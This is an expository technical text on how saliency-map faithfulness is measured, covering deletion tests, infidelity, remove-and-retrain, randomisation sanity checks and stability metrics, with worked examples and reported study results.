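Deletion uses only the order of the scores. Two maps that rank the pixels identically get the same result, even if one gives the top two pixels 10 and 9 and the other gives them 10 and 0.1. Several other metrics also use the size of the scores.

Sensitivity-n, which Ancona and colleagues proposed in 2017, generalises completeness. A method satisfies it if, for every set of n features, their scores add up to the drop in output when those features are set to their baseline values. When n is the total number of features, sensitivity-n is the same as completeness. When n is 1, each feature's score must equal the drop in output from removing that feature alone.

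In the example, gradient times input gives the scores (2, 2, 1), which satisfy the property for n = 1 but not for n = 2 or n = 3, because of the double counting. Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline gives (1, 1, 1), which adds up to the correct total of 3 but fails for n = 1, since removing x₁ alone lowers the output by 2. No list of three scores satisfies the property for every n, because n = 1 requires (2, 2, 1), which adds up to 5, and n = 3 requires a total of 3. Ancona and colleagues prove that the methods they studied satisfy the property for all n only when the model behaves linearly.

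Since exact agreement is unattainable, they measure how closely the scores match the effect of removing features. They draw 100 random sets of n features from an image, add up the scores in each set, and compute the Pearson correlation between these sums and the drops in the network's output when each set is removed. A correlation of 1 means the sums and drops lie on a rising straight line, and −1 means they lie on a falling one.

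The result can depend heavily on n. For single features in the example, gradient times input predicts drops of 2, 2 and 1, all correct, so the correlation is 1. For pairs it predicts 4, 3 and 3, while the true drops are 2, 3 and 3, and the correlation is −1. The pure gradient gets 0.5 and −0.5. (Three data points make the swing extreme, but a real photograph has far more interacting pixels.)

In 2017, Ancona and colleagues averaged this correlation over about a thousand samples from each of several image and text datasets. Occlusion, which removes one feature at a time, was best at identifying a few important features. Its correlation fell for larger sets of features, where methods such as Integrated Gradients did better. On a shallow, nearly linear text classifier, all the methods agreed and correlated almost perfectly with the drops. On Inception V3, a much larger image network, the gradient-based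 methods often got the sign of the effect wrong. Ancona and colleagues left out the pure gradient because its usual form, an absolute value, cannot distinguish evidence for a class from evidence against it.

Faithfulness correlation, from *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations* (Bhatt, Weller and Moura, 2020), is almost the same measurement with the size of the sets fixed in advance:

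correlation over random sets S of ( Σᵢ∈S φᵢ , f(x) − f(x with S at the baseline) )

where φᵢ is the score of feature i. Multiplying every score by the same positive number leaves the result unchanged.

Monotonicity correlation, from *On quantitative aspects of model interpretability* (Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez, 2020), replaces one feature at a time with random values and measures how much worse the prediction gets on average. It then computes the rank correlation, across features, between this change and the absolute value of the feature's score. A rank correlation uses only the order of the values, so the test checks whether the prediction gets worse when the replaced feature has a score that is larger in absolute value.

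The result can depend on how the test removes a feature. If it replaces each input with random values spread equally widely around the current one, changing x₂ does the most damage, because the network multiplies its changes by 2, and changing x₁ or x₃ does equal but smaller damage. The pure gradient (1, 2, 1) matches this order and gets a correlation of 1, while gradient times input gets 0.5. If the test instead sets each input to zero, the damage is 2, 2 and 1. Gradient times input matches this order, and the two methods swap correlations.

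### Infidelity

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, make the kind of change an explicit part of the metric. Let I be the amount taken away from the input, drawn from whatever distribution the user cares about, and let Φ be the map. The infidelity is

mean over I of ( I·Φ − [f(x) − f(x − I)] )²

The first term is the drop the map predicts and the second is the drop that occurs, so a lower value is better. The perturbation I could replace the whole image with a baseline, remove a random square, or replace the image with a noisy baseline.

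Take three removals from the example, with equal weight:

| I | Drop predicted by the gradient | Actual drop | Squared error, gradient | Squared error, all-zero map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0, 0) | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| (2, 1, 0) | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| (0, 0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Mean | | | 4/3 | 3 |

All of the gradient's error comes from the middle row, which removes the two interacting inputs together. The all-zero map, which predicts no drops, has an infidelity of 3, so any map with a higher infidelity is less accurate on these drops than assuming there are none.

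The map with the lowest infidelity isn't necessarily the most sensible one. For these three removals, the map (1, 0, 1) has an infidelity of zero, even though it gives x₂ a score of zero and removing x₂ alone lowers the output by 2. If the removal (0, 1, 0) is added, this map and the gradient both have an infidelity of 1. The map with the lowest infidelity is then (2/3, 4/3, 1), which still has an infidelity of 1/3 because no single list of scores can represent the product.

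Yeh and colleagues prove that many attributions are optimal for some choice of the perturbation I. If the perturbation changes one feature by a vanishingly small amount, the best map is the pure gradient. If it sets one feature at a time to zero, the best map, once multiplied by the input, is occlusion. A particular distribution over sets of features leads to Shapley values. High infidelity for the gradient therefore means that the perturbations were too large, or the perturbed features interacted too much, for the slope at one point to predict the effect.

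"On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations" (2019) reports results on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. With a noisy baseline as the perturbation, the infidelity was 4.12 for the gradient, 2.75 for Integrated Gradients and 1.84 for SmoothGrad. The map computed to minimise this infidelity scored 0.51, as expected from how it was made. On ImageNet photographs with random squares removed, the gradient multiplied by the image scored 0.25, SmoothGrad 0.24 and Guided Backpropagation 0.15. Guided Backpropagation tends to reconstruct the input image, so its low score suggests that low infidelity is weak evidence that a map describes the network.

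#### Infidelity depends on the scale of the map

Multiply the gradient in the example by a constant c. The ranking stays the same, so deletion and insertion cannot tell the difference. The infidelity for the three removals becomes

(21c² − 26c + 9) / 3

At c = 1 this is 4/3, and at c = 2 it is about 13.7, far worse than the all-zero map. The minimum is about 0.32, at c ≈ 0.62, because shrinking the whole map partly cancels the double counting.

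Software often rescales maps for display, and rescaling them before the evaluation can change the result. One remedy is to multiply each map by its own best-fitting constant first. The published definition doesn't include this step, but Captum, a widely used library of attribution methods, offers it as an option. Whether to use it depends on what the map is claimed to show. A map meant to predict the size of a drop should keep its original scale, because values ten times too large would make the prediction wrong. The scale doesn't matter for a heatmap, which readers use only to compare regions.

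Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that infidelity and two tests that delete or keep the top-ranked features can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders.

### Inputs the network has never seen

The main objection to all these tests is that they rely on out-of-distribution inputs. The output may fall because the removed part contained evidence the network used, or because the network wasn't trained on inputs with parts missing.

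The example can show how serious this is. Suppose that x₁ is always exactly twice x₂ in real data, as it is at (2, 1, 1), and compare f with a second function:

h(x) = x₁·x₂ + x₃ + ½(x₁ − 2x₂)²

The last term and its slope are zero on every realistic input, so the two functions give the same outputs and gradients on all of them. But setting x₁ to zero produces (0, 1, 1), which never occurs in real data. There f gives 1 and h gives 3, so removing x₁ lowers the output of f by 2 and leaves the output of h unchanged. Training data cannot determine which of the two functions a network learns.

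The removal test correctly measures what each function does at (0, 1, 1), but a user who asks why the network gave 3 for an ordinary input may not care what it does with an impossible one. The gradient avoids this problem because it is computed at the real input, although Samek and colleagues' result on SUN397 suggests that even a real input can be too unfamiliar.

### Removing and retraining

In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2019) proposed a way round the objection called ROAR ("remove and retrain"). They used each attribution method to rank the pixels in every training and test image, replaced a top fraction of between 10% and 90% with the average colour, and trained a new network from scratch on the altered images. Because the new network is trained on images with gaps, the gaps themselves should no longer lower its accuracy.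 If its accuracy still falls, the removed pixels must have contained information that it could not get from the remaining ones. A faster fall in accuracy as more pixels are removed indicates a better ranking.

As a control, Hooker and colleagues replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs and retrained a network on the altered images. It still classified about 64% of the test images correctly, compared with about 77% for intact photographs. In an ordinary deletion test, where the network isn't retrained, most of the drop in accuracy after removing that many pixels must therefore come from the unfamiliar input.

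Pure gradients, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation did no better than random rankings in these experiments. Averaging them over noisy copies of the image, as SmoothGrad does, didn't help. But two variants did much better than random. SmoothGrad-Squared squares the gradients before averaging, and VarGrad takes their variance across the noisy copies.

ROAR produced the best-known negative result about pure gradients, but it does not quite test faithfulness, because it measures the accuracy of a new network. That network may solve the task differently from the network that produced the map.

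#### Why the data affect the result

If x₁ is always twice x₂, a model retrained with x₁ removed from all the data can still compute f exactly, as 2x₂² + x₃. A model retrained without x₂ can also compute f exactly, so accuracy falls only when x₃ is removed, provided x₃ varies independently. ROAR would therefore rank x₃ as the most important single input, although removing it from the original function has the smallest effect of the three.

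Both results are correct, but they measure different things. Removing pixels with the function fixed shows what f uses, while retraining shows which information the dataset contains only once. Neighbouring pixels in photographs are strongly correlated, so a map could mark exactly the pixels a network relies on and still score badly in the retraining test, because a retrained network would find the same information in the pixels next to them. Shanklin and colleagues leave ROAR out of their common framework for faithfulness criteria for a related reason, namely that it changes the model as well as the input.

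Retraining is useful for finding where the predictive information in a dataset lies, for example when deciding which measurements to keep collecting. It is a poor way to find out whether a particular deployed classifier relied on a watermark.

#### Comparing the top with the bottom

Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) also retrain in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, but they compare the two ends of a ranking. One network learns from images that keep only the top k% of pixels, and another from images that keep only the bottom k%. Their score is

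DiffROAR(k) = accuracy with the top k% − accuracy with the bottom k%

A random ranking should give a score of about zero. A positive score means the pixels with large gradients were more useful for the task than those with small ones, and a negative score means the reverse. Both networks see the same number of pixels, so the damage from having so few should roughly cancel out.

In tests on four image collections and two kinds of network, the size of the gradient often did not indicate which pixels were useful to networks trained in the standard way. It was a better guide for adversarially trained networks, which learn from images altered slightly to mislead them. Adversarial training makes the output less responsive to small changes in the image, so this result fits Srinivas and Fleuret's 2020 finding that gradients from smoother networks were better at identifying dispensable pixels.

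The same formula succeeded on one kind of network and failed on the other, so taking derivatives is not in itself the problem. Two explanations for the failures remain. The standard networks may have responded to pixels that are of little use for the task, in which case their gradients described them correctly. Or they may have relied on useful pixels that their gradients didn't identify. Retraining can't separate these explanations, because a new network's accuracy measures how useful the pixels are, not how much the old network relied on them.

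### Filling the gaps without retraining

Retraining has a further problem, because the shape of the removed areas can reveal the class. For example, a map might put its top scores in the upper left corner for every husky and in the upper right for every wolf, regardless of what the network used. Once those pixels are replaced with grey, a patch on the left identifies a husky. A retrained network will learn to use the patch, and its accuracy will stay high even if the animal is unrecognisable.

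If the locations of the missing pixels reveal the label, a map scores too low in ROAR, where high accuracy after removal counts against it, and too high in tests that keep only the top pixels, where high accuracy counts in its favour. Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023), in *Don't be fooled*, warn that retrained networks can give high scores to methods that encode the label in these locations.

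*A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) proposes an alternative designed to address this problem, called ROAD, for "remove and debias". ROAD replaces each missing pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise. Pixels directly above, below or beside it get a weight of 1/6 each, and diagonal neighbours get 1/12 each. Where neighbouring pixels are missing too, their averages depend on one another, so the program solves for all of them at once. This produces a smooth patch without a clear outline, which makes the shape of the gap harder to detect and the image closer to a real photograph. The original network then classifies the image without retraining.

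Rong and colleagues found that the new filling made removal tests more consistent. Tests that removed the most important pixels first had often ranked the same methods differently from tests that removed the least important first, and the new filling brought these rankings closer together. It also required up to 99% less computation than retraining.

ROAD keeps the network fixed, as a test of faithfulness must. But if a pixel's neighbours predict it well, the filled-in value will be close to the original and the output will hardly change. In the example, filling in x₁ from x₂ gives 2 again, so x₁ appears not to matter. Like ROAR, ROAD then gives a low value to information that is available nearby, however much the network uses it. A photograph with a large smooth patch is also still unusual, though less so than one with a black patch.

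### A test of the tests on breast scans

*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) shows how much the replacement can matter for images outside the usual collections of photographs. The researchers used 1,022 MRI scans of single breasts, labelled as showing no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one. They trained a classifier on 792 of the scans and tested seven kinds of saliency map on 116. The classifier is a vision transformer, a network that cuts an image into patches and combines information from them through a mechanism called attention.

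They ran the deletion test with four kinds of removal. Black and white masking used values far outside the range of any real scan. A third version used the darkest value in the scan itself. The fourth, attention masking, left the picture alone and blocked the chosen patches inside the network, so that no other patch could receive information from them. The areas for a random ranking and three of the methods were as follows (lower is better):

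| Ranking | Black | White | Darkest value in scan | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

All three methods use gradients to weight the network's internal signals. Grad-CAM and HiResCAM weight the activity of a later layer, and Gradient Attention Rollout weights the attention between patches. The study therefore doesn't directly test explanations that use gradients alone.

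With black masking, every method is within about 0.01 of the random ranking, so this test alone would suggest that the maps are worthless. With attention masking, the best two are 0.176 better than random. Poolpol and colleagues attribute the difference to out-of-distribution artefacts and recommend attention masking. The confidence probably collapsed as soon as extreme values appeared anywhere in the scan, in which case a good ranking could do little better than a bad one.

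They also report that the ranking of the methods depends on the replacement. The order of the top two methods does change with the replacement, but their confidence intervals overlap in all four columns. The evidence for a gap between the methods and the random ranking is stronger.

The choice of class also had a large effect. The maps in the table explain one class, whereas some attention maps show where information flows without reference to any class. To compare the two kinds fairly, Poolpol and colleagues averaged the class-specific maps over all three classes. With attention masking, this raised Grad-CAM's deletion area from 0.336 to 0.475, which moved it from joint first place to last among the class-free maps. Gradient Attention Rollout rose from 0.336 to 0.409, about level with the 0.407 of a plain attention map. Part of these methods' apparent advantage therefore came from using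 information about the class being explained. But averaging is only one way to remove that information, and it may work poorly for Grad-CAM.

Poolpol and colleagues note that the size of the patches and the choice between tracking the predicted or the true class can also affect such tests, but they did not vary either. Older evidence suggests that size matters. When Ancona and colleagues covered parts of a photograph with grey squares in 2017, the resulting map concentrated on the main subject only if the squares were large. Small squares leave enough of an object visible for a network to recognise it.

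The classifier was right on only 57% of the test scans. That doesn't invalidate the comparison, because a map can accurately explain a mediocre network, but one network and one small test set are limited evidence for recommending Grad-CAM to hospitals. The evidence about black masking is more useful, because it gives a reason to distrust any deletion result in which all the methods score close to random.

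### Maps that make the answer look too certain

A map made to explain a particular class can also score higher by leaving out the evidence against that class. Jethani and colleagues call this label leakage and give the example of a hospital discharge summary. Suppose the summary contains the phrase "denies chest pain", and the model predicts a 55% chance of readmission from the full text. A map for "readmitted" may rank the word "denies" low because it counts against readmission. If a test then keeps only the top-ranked words, the patient seems to have chest pain, and the predicted probability rises to 80%.

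This map scores better than the complete document in a test that rewards high probability for the correct label. Jethani and colleagues prove that this can happen on average over a whole dataset if the method receives the true label. The chosen words then contain information about the answer that the full input does not, because the method used the answer to choose them.

Using the network's predicted class prevents this kind of leak on average, since the prediction depends only on the input. A milder leak is still possible. For some inputs, the network can give the predicted class a higher probability from the top-scoring features alone than from the full input. This affects insertion because any early rise in that probability improves the score. A map can get a large area under the curve by ranking the evidence against the predicted class last, even if that evidence affected the network's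 original prediction.

Jethani and colleagues tested ten methods in 2023 on electrocardiograms, retinal photographs and discharge summaries to measure the leak. They trained a single network on inputs with random parts missing, which avoided retraining one for each method. This network learns to handle gaps, but it isn't trained on the gaps that any particular map would produce, so it can't learn to use their shape. They then gave it the top-scoring features in growing numbers and recorded the log-likelihood of the true label, which is higher when the network gives that label more probability.

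When the methods received the true label, many of them scored higher with a subset of the features than with the full input, on all three datasets. Leakage of the label could produce this result, but so could an imperfect evaluation network. As a control, Jethani and colleagues used methods that try to preserve the probabilities of all the classes and that provably cannot leak the label on average. These exceeded the full-input score only slightly, so the larger excess for the other methods is probably due mostly to leakage.

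With predicted classes, the ranking of the methods changed between datasets. Grad-CAM came second of ten on the electrocardiograms and last on the retinal photographs. Integrated Gradients came second on the retinal photographs and second to last on the electrocardiograms, just ahead of SmoothGrad. On the discharge summaries, the methods were too close together for the ranking to mean much. The evaluation network is also different from the one that produced the maps. Jethani and colleagues checked that it performed as well as the original on complete inputs, but two networks with the same accuracy may still rely on different features.

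They did not test the pure gradient, though how it is drawn should affect how much it leaks. A map that keeps the signs can rank pixels that lower the class score at the bottom, much like the word "denies". Taking absolute values, as Simonyan and colleagues did, ranks pixels with large gradients at the top, whether they raise or lower the score. That probably makes the map less likely to hide counter-evidence, but it may also lower its score in an insertion test.

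## Tests that scramble the network or disturb the input

An edge detector is a program that marks sharp changes of brightness in a picture. Its output can look like a good saliency map, because objects have outlines and people expect the evidence for an object to lie on the object. But an edge detector doesn't use a network, so it can't explain one. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) compared saliency maps with edge detector outputs in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* and found some of them strikingly similar. To tell them apart, they proposed scrambling the network and checking whether the map changes.

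### Randomising the weights and the labels

Weight randomisation starts from a trained network. The tester replaces the weights of the last layer, which computes the logits, with random numbers, recomputes the map for the same image, and compares it with the original. Then the tester randomises the next layer down as well, and so on until the whole network is random. In a variant, the tester randomises only one layer at a time and keeps the trained weights in the others. The scrambled network can no longer classify anything, so its map should differ from the trained network's map.

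In label randomisation, the tester shuffles the labels of the training images and trains a new network of the same design on them. This network can only memorise which label goes with which image. Adebayo and colleagues trained such networks until they classified more than 95% of the training images correctly, but the networks did no better than guessing on new images. If a method gives the same map for this network as for one trained on the true labels, the map can't be showing how images relate to labels. Their example of data with random labels is a set of CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses.

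They ran the weight test on Inception v3, a large ImageNet classifier that they randomised in 17 blocks, and on small networks trained on MNIST and on Fashion MNIST, a similar collection with pictures of clothing. They used four measures of similarity between two maps:

- the rank correlation of the scores, with their plus and minus signs
- the rank correlation of the absolute values of the scores
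- SSIM, the structural similarity index, which compares small windows of two pictures by their average brightness, contrast and pattern, and equals 1 for identical pictures
- the correlation between two summaries of which way the edges run in each part of the map, known as histograms of oriented gradients (HOG)

To see what a low value looks like, they compared the gradient maps of 50 ImageNet photographs with random noise. All four averages were within 0.002 of zero.

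The pure gradient passed because its maps changed when the weights did. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed on every network. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies a Guided Backpropagation map by a Grad-CAM map. Adebayo and colleagues also tried Guided Backpropagation on a network trained to estimate children's ages from bone X-rays. The trained network's map was virtually indistinguishable from that of a network with completely random weights.

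For gradient times input and Integrated Gradients, the result depended on the measure. When the rank correlation took the signs of the attributions into account, it dropped to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random, and on Inception v3 the curves for both methods matched the pure gradient's. The correlation stayed higher when signs were ignored, and a person could still make out the bird in the photograph after several blocks of randomisation. Both methods multiply gradients by the image. Adebayo and colleagues replaced the gradient with random numbers and found that the image still dominated the product. On MNIST the background is zero, so the product is zero there for any network.

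Adebayo and colleagues count Grad-CAM among the methods that pass, but its maps on Inception v3 stayed about as similar to the originals, as measured by SSIM, as those of Guided Backpropagation.

The label test gave similar results in 2018. Maps from the pure gradient and SmoothGrad changed substantially when the network had only memorised random labels, but Guided Backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten digit as positive evidence.

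### Why Guided Backpropagation hardly depends on the upper layers

A small calculation suggests why the top weights matter so little once Guided Backpropagation has applied its extra ReLU to the backward signal.

Suppose pixel A feeds 1,000 active units with a weight of 1 each, and pixel B feeds another 1,000 with a weight of 0.2 each. Random weights of +1 or −1 connect all these units to the logit. The pure gradient sums the signals from all of a pixel's units, so the positive and negative signals nearly cancel. A's score is typically within about 32 of zero and B's within about 6. Redrawing the random weights changes the scores and often flips their signs.

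Guided Backpropagation discards negative signals before they reach the pixels. About half the units still contribute, so A gets about 500 ± 16 and B gets about 100 ± 3. Redrawing the top weights changes which units contribute but barely changes the totals. If the trained top weights had a similar mix of positive and negative values, the trained network's map would look the same too. The map would then show which pixels are strongly connected to active units in the lower layer, regardless of how the upper layer uses those units.

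Sixt and colleagues repeated the weight test with more methods and found that others besides Guided Backpropagation failed. All the modified backward rules they tried except DeepLIFT gave maps that didn't depend on the later layers, which agrees with their proof that long products of non-negative matrices lose information about the class. For some of these rules, randomising the last layer only flipped the sign of the whole map. Such a flip would greatly lower SSIM, so they compared the original map with both the new map and its inverse, and kept the higher score.

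In 2025, *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* still treated this insensitivity as an established fact that needed explaining. It also noted that modified backward rules have helped people detect spurious correlations, such as a network relying on snow to recognise a wolf. Both can be true, because a map of what the lower layers pick up can still reveal snow.

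### What a pass is worth

A method that gives the same map for any weights fails the test completely, and its maps contain no information about the network. But a method can pass without explaining anything. For example, a program could use the network's weights to seed a random number generator and print the resulting noise as a map. Changing any weight would change the whole map, so the program would pass perfectly.

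The pure gradient is almost guaranteed to pass. In a linear model the gradient is the list of weights, as Adebayo and colleagues point out, so random weights give a random map. Passing therefore rules out the worst possibility, that the map is only a processed copy of the photograph, but it doesn't support any of the stronger claims about removal or recognition. It also doesn't show which output score to use, because the two classifiers from earlier, which give the same probabilities but different logit gradients, would both pass.

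An explanation that looks like the output of an edge detector can still be correct. Adebayo and colleagues work out the gradient for a network with a single layer of 3-by-3 filters, whose outputs go through a ReLU and are then added up. The gradient at each pixel depends on the filter's weights and on which of the nine ReLUs around that pixel are on. In an even patch of sky, all nine are in the same state, so neighbouring pixels get the same score, but at an edge the states differ and so do the scores. The pure gradient therefore traces edges in this network, and this is correct because it reflects how the network responds.

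#### When a good map should stay the same

Correct maps for two different networks may be similar. An MNIST picture contains only a white digit on a black background, so any network, even a random one, probably responds to the strokes. If the random network does, correct maps for the random and trained networks both mark the digit.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, make this objection in causal terms. They want to know how the network affects the map, but the task influences both the network, which is trained on it, and the image, which comes from it. The comparison may therefore reflect the task as much as the method. A natural remedy is to try tasks where trained and random networks should respond to different parts of the image.

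In one task, a network learned to detect whether the bottom half of an MNIST digit had been deleted. In another, each digit had a rectangle, a circle or nothing added to it, and one network learned to identify the addition while another learned to identify the digit. A third task used pairs of small photographs, such as an espresso next to a baboon, where only one of the two determined the label. On these tasks, maps from both the pure gradient and Guided Backpropagation looked clearly different from those of a random network. For the digits with shapes and the pairs of photographs, both methods marked the object that determined the label.

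Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the sanity check gives no reason to prefer the pure gradient to Guided Backpropagation, and that it may be too weak to distinguish between methods at all. They show that Guided Backpropagation does depend on the network, contrary to what some of the wording in 2018 implied. But they present example maps rather than similarity scores, and they compare networks that differ in more than their last layers. A method that used only the lower layers could produce these results, because training on a different task changes those layers too. The narrower finding still holds that the map barely changes when only the last layer is random, even though that layer turns the features into a class.

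### What survives when the top layers are random

Researchers often use weight randomisation to rank methods, assuming that a bigger change in the map means a better explanation. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023) argue against this in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations*. They started from a conflict between two kinds of test. On three ImageNet classifiers, Guided Backpropagation did worse under weight randomisation than the pure gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients. But it did substantially better than those three methods when they replaced the top-ranked patches of each photograph with patches from a blurred copy and measured how much the prediction fell.

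Part of the explanation lies in how SSIM treats noise. One of its two factors is

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of the two maps within a window, σ_AB is their covariance, and C is a small constant. Take windows with a variance of 1 in both maps. If the maps are unrelated noise, the covariance is 0 and the factor is close to 0, the best possible result for a method under test. If the maps share half their pattern, so that the covariance is 0.5, the factor is about 0.5. Binder and colleagues prove that when the covariance can't be negative, uncorrelated noise gives the lowest expected value. Gradients of deep ReLU networks statistically resemble noise, which helps them in this test whether or not they describe the network.

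Binder and colleagues also argue that a faithful map should keep part of its pattern when only the top layers are randomised. For example, if no unit in the lower layers responds to a patch of lake, the output can't respond to it either, whatever the upper weights are. A correct map therefore shows the lake as dark both before and after randomisation. Skip connections can have a similar effect. In a ResNet, they carry the signal past each group of layers and add it back unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised a single layer of a ResNet-34, the new logits were still clearly correlated with the old ones, so a faithful map could be expected to stay similar.

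A third argument applies to any ReLU network. Suppose two units have activities of 10 and 1, and the layer above multiplies each by its own random weight, drawn from a normal distribution centered on zero. If the larger unit contributes positively, the smaller one contributes more only about 3% of the time. The parts of the image that strongly activate the lower layers therefore usually still dominate the output, even though the random weights have made that output meaningless.

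Binder and colleagues don't dispute that a map should depend on the weights. In the 2022 preprint of their paper, they conclude that the similarity score should be used only to check whether randomisation has any effect, not to compare methods that pass. That seems right. Their use of the patch test to support Guided Backpropagation is less convincing. ImageNet photographs usually show one main object, and covering its most detailed parts will worsen most classifiers' predictions. A map that traces detail could therefore do well on the patch test without depending on the upper layers, much as Guided Backpropagation got a low infidelity in Yeh and colleagues' experiments.

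### Revised versions of the weight test

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) tried to repair the test in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, which extends *Sanity Checks Revisited* (Hedström et al., 2023). Both versions avoid the problem with the upper layers, either by randomising from the bottom up or by using only a fully random network.

Smooth MPRT (short for "model parameter randomisation test") tries to reduce noise by averaging each map over 50 slightly noisy copies of the image before comparing the trained network with the randomised one. In 2024 experiments with VGG-16 and ResNet-18 on ImageNet, this made the gradient-based methods look worse and hardly affected the modified backward rules, as Binder and colleagues' argument predicts. However, the largest gap in SSIM between methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16, and from about 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18.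 Either much of the noise remained after averaging, or most of the gap has some other cause.

Efficient MPRT drops the comparison of the two maps. It sorts the scores in each map into bins and computes the entropy ξ, which is low when most scores fall in one bin and high when they are spread evenly. The result is

(ξ of the random network's map − ξ of the trained network's map) / ξ of the trained network's map

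The idea is that a random network has no clear answer, so its map should be more disordered. If 90 of 100 pixels fall in one bin and 10 in another, the entropy is about 0.33. If randomisation spreads all 100 pixels evenly over four bins, the entropy rises to about 1.39 and the score is about 3.3.

A histogram doesn't record where the pixels are. If the ten bright pixels moved from a dog's head to the grass, the histogram would stay the same and the score would be zero, as if the map hadn't changed. A map whose pixel scores already fill the bins evenly can't score above zero. This test probably puts noisy maps, which the original test favoured, at a disadvantage.

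This changes the rankings. Hedström and colleagues compared ten methods on four combinations of network and dataset, and Guided Backpropagation now ranked above the pure gradient and SmoothGrad. No method was best in every setting. In some settings, a purely random map ranked above Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad or ε-LRP, although only by small margins. This suggests that the test may not reliably detect uninformative maps, which is its purpose.

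They also scored the reliability of the tests themselves from 0 to 1, by checking whether a test's results stayed steady under tiny disturbances and changed under large ones. In 16 comparisons, the original test never came first, though the revisions improved reliability only a little. The original scored between 0.52 and 0.69 and the revised versions between 0.53 and 0.74, and many of the differences were within the margin of error.

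Hedström and colleagues conclude that all ten methods, including Guided Backpropagation, pass the yes-or-no check, because each method's maps changed to some extent when the network was randomised. This doesn't contradict Sixt and colleagues, since randomising all the layers will alter a map that depends on the lower ones, while randomising only the last layer may not. Anyone who reports that a method passed should therefore say which layers were randomised.

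### Comparing the maps for two classes

The Random Logit test changes which class is explained without changing the network. Sixt and colleagues compute one map for the true class and another for a randomly chosen class, then measure their similarity with SSIM. Low similarity counts as a good result because the last layer uses different weights to produce the two logits, so a method that uses those weights should usually give two different maps.

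The test takes little compute and never produces an unrealistic network or image. It also matters to users, because a map that is the same for "husky" and "wolf" can't help explain why the network chose one over the other. But a correct method can also produce very similar maps. In the earlier classifier, the husky logit is 2x₁ + 100x₂ and the wolf logit is 100x₂, so their gradients are (2, 100) and (0, 100), with a cosine similarity of 0.9998. Both gradients are correct despite looking like a failure, because the logits respond to almost the same thing.

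Switching from logits to probabilities removes the shared part but can cause another problem. With two classes, the probabilities add up to one, so their gradients are exact opposites. A map with signs shows this difference, but a map of absolute values is identical for both classes. The result of Random Logit therefore depends on which score the map explains and whether the map shows signs.

The result also depends on the choice of the second class. If the true class is "husky", it is reasonable for the map of another sled dog to mark the same fur, but less reasonable for the map of "soup bowl" to do so. Drawing one random class per image averages over easy and hard comparisons. Because the test relies on SSIM, it also rewards noise, as weight randomisation does, so a method that produced new noise for every class would score extremely well.

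### Stability

Suppose a doctor has two scans of the same patient that look identical, and the network gives both the same diagnosis. If the saliency maps for the two scans highlight different organs, the doctor will probably stop trusting the maps.

Yeh and colleagues, in the same 2019 paper that introduced infidelity, measure this kind of instability with Max-Sensitivity. With Φ(x) as the map for input x, and a radius r chosen by the tester, it is

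max ‖Φ(y) − Φ(x)‖, over all inputs y with ‖y − x‖ ≤ r

or in words, the largest change in the map that any change to the input of size r or less can cause. A lower value means a more stable map. Nobody can try every nearby image, so in practice the tester samples some of them and takes the largest change found, which can only underestimate the true maximum. As with infidelity, the result depends on the scale of the map, so maps need a common scale before anyone compares them.

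For the function x₁·x₂ + x₃ from the removal tests, the gradient is (x₂, x₁, 1). Moving the input by up to r changes the gradient by up to r, so its Max-Sensitivity is r. The gradient of a ReLU network instead stays constant until some unit switches on or off, and then it jumps. With f(x) = ReLU(x), the gradient is 1 at x = 0.01 and 0 at x = −0.01. Max-Sensitivity at x = 0.01 is therefore 0 for a radius of 0.005 and 1 for a radius of 0.02, so a small change in the radius can determine whether a map looks perfectly stable.

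#### Whether instability is a fault

A deliberate search can find the worst cases, which random sampling tends to miss. Ghorbani and colleagues in 2017 and Dombrowski and colleagues in 2019 showed that small, carefully chosen changes to an image can greatly alter its saliency map while the network's output stays practically the same. Whether these results prove that saliency maps are unreliable, as people often claim, depends on what the maps are supposed to describe.

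Adding the fast ripple from Srinivas and Fleuret's argument to a straight line gives an example:

f(x) = x + 0.001·sin(1,000,000x)

At x = 0 the function's slope is 1,001. At x = 0.00000314, where the sine has completed half a wave, the slope is about −999. The output has changed by about three millionths, while the gradient map has gone from strongly positive to strongly negative. Both maps are correct because the slope does change this sharply, and a stable map would fail to show that change.

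For the pure gradient, Max-Sensitivity describes the network more than the method, because it measures how quickly the gradient changes near x, which is the network's curvature. A high value is a good reason to be wary of the network or to train a smoother one, but it doesn't show that the gradient was wrong at x or at the nearby input it was compared with.

Still, the critics have a point about how people use maps. A doctor wants to know about the scan, including every copy that differs only by invisible noise, rather than one exact list of pixel values. In the example, someone who concludes from the slope of −999 that raising x lowers the output will be wrong for any change large enough to notice, because over such distances the output rises at a rate of about 1. The gradient is correct, but only for a region too small to be of interest. Smoothing it over nearby inputs gives a more stable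 map of a larger region, but the smoothed map is a different quantity and needs its own evidence.

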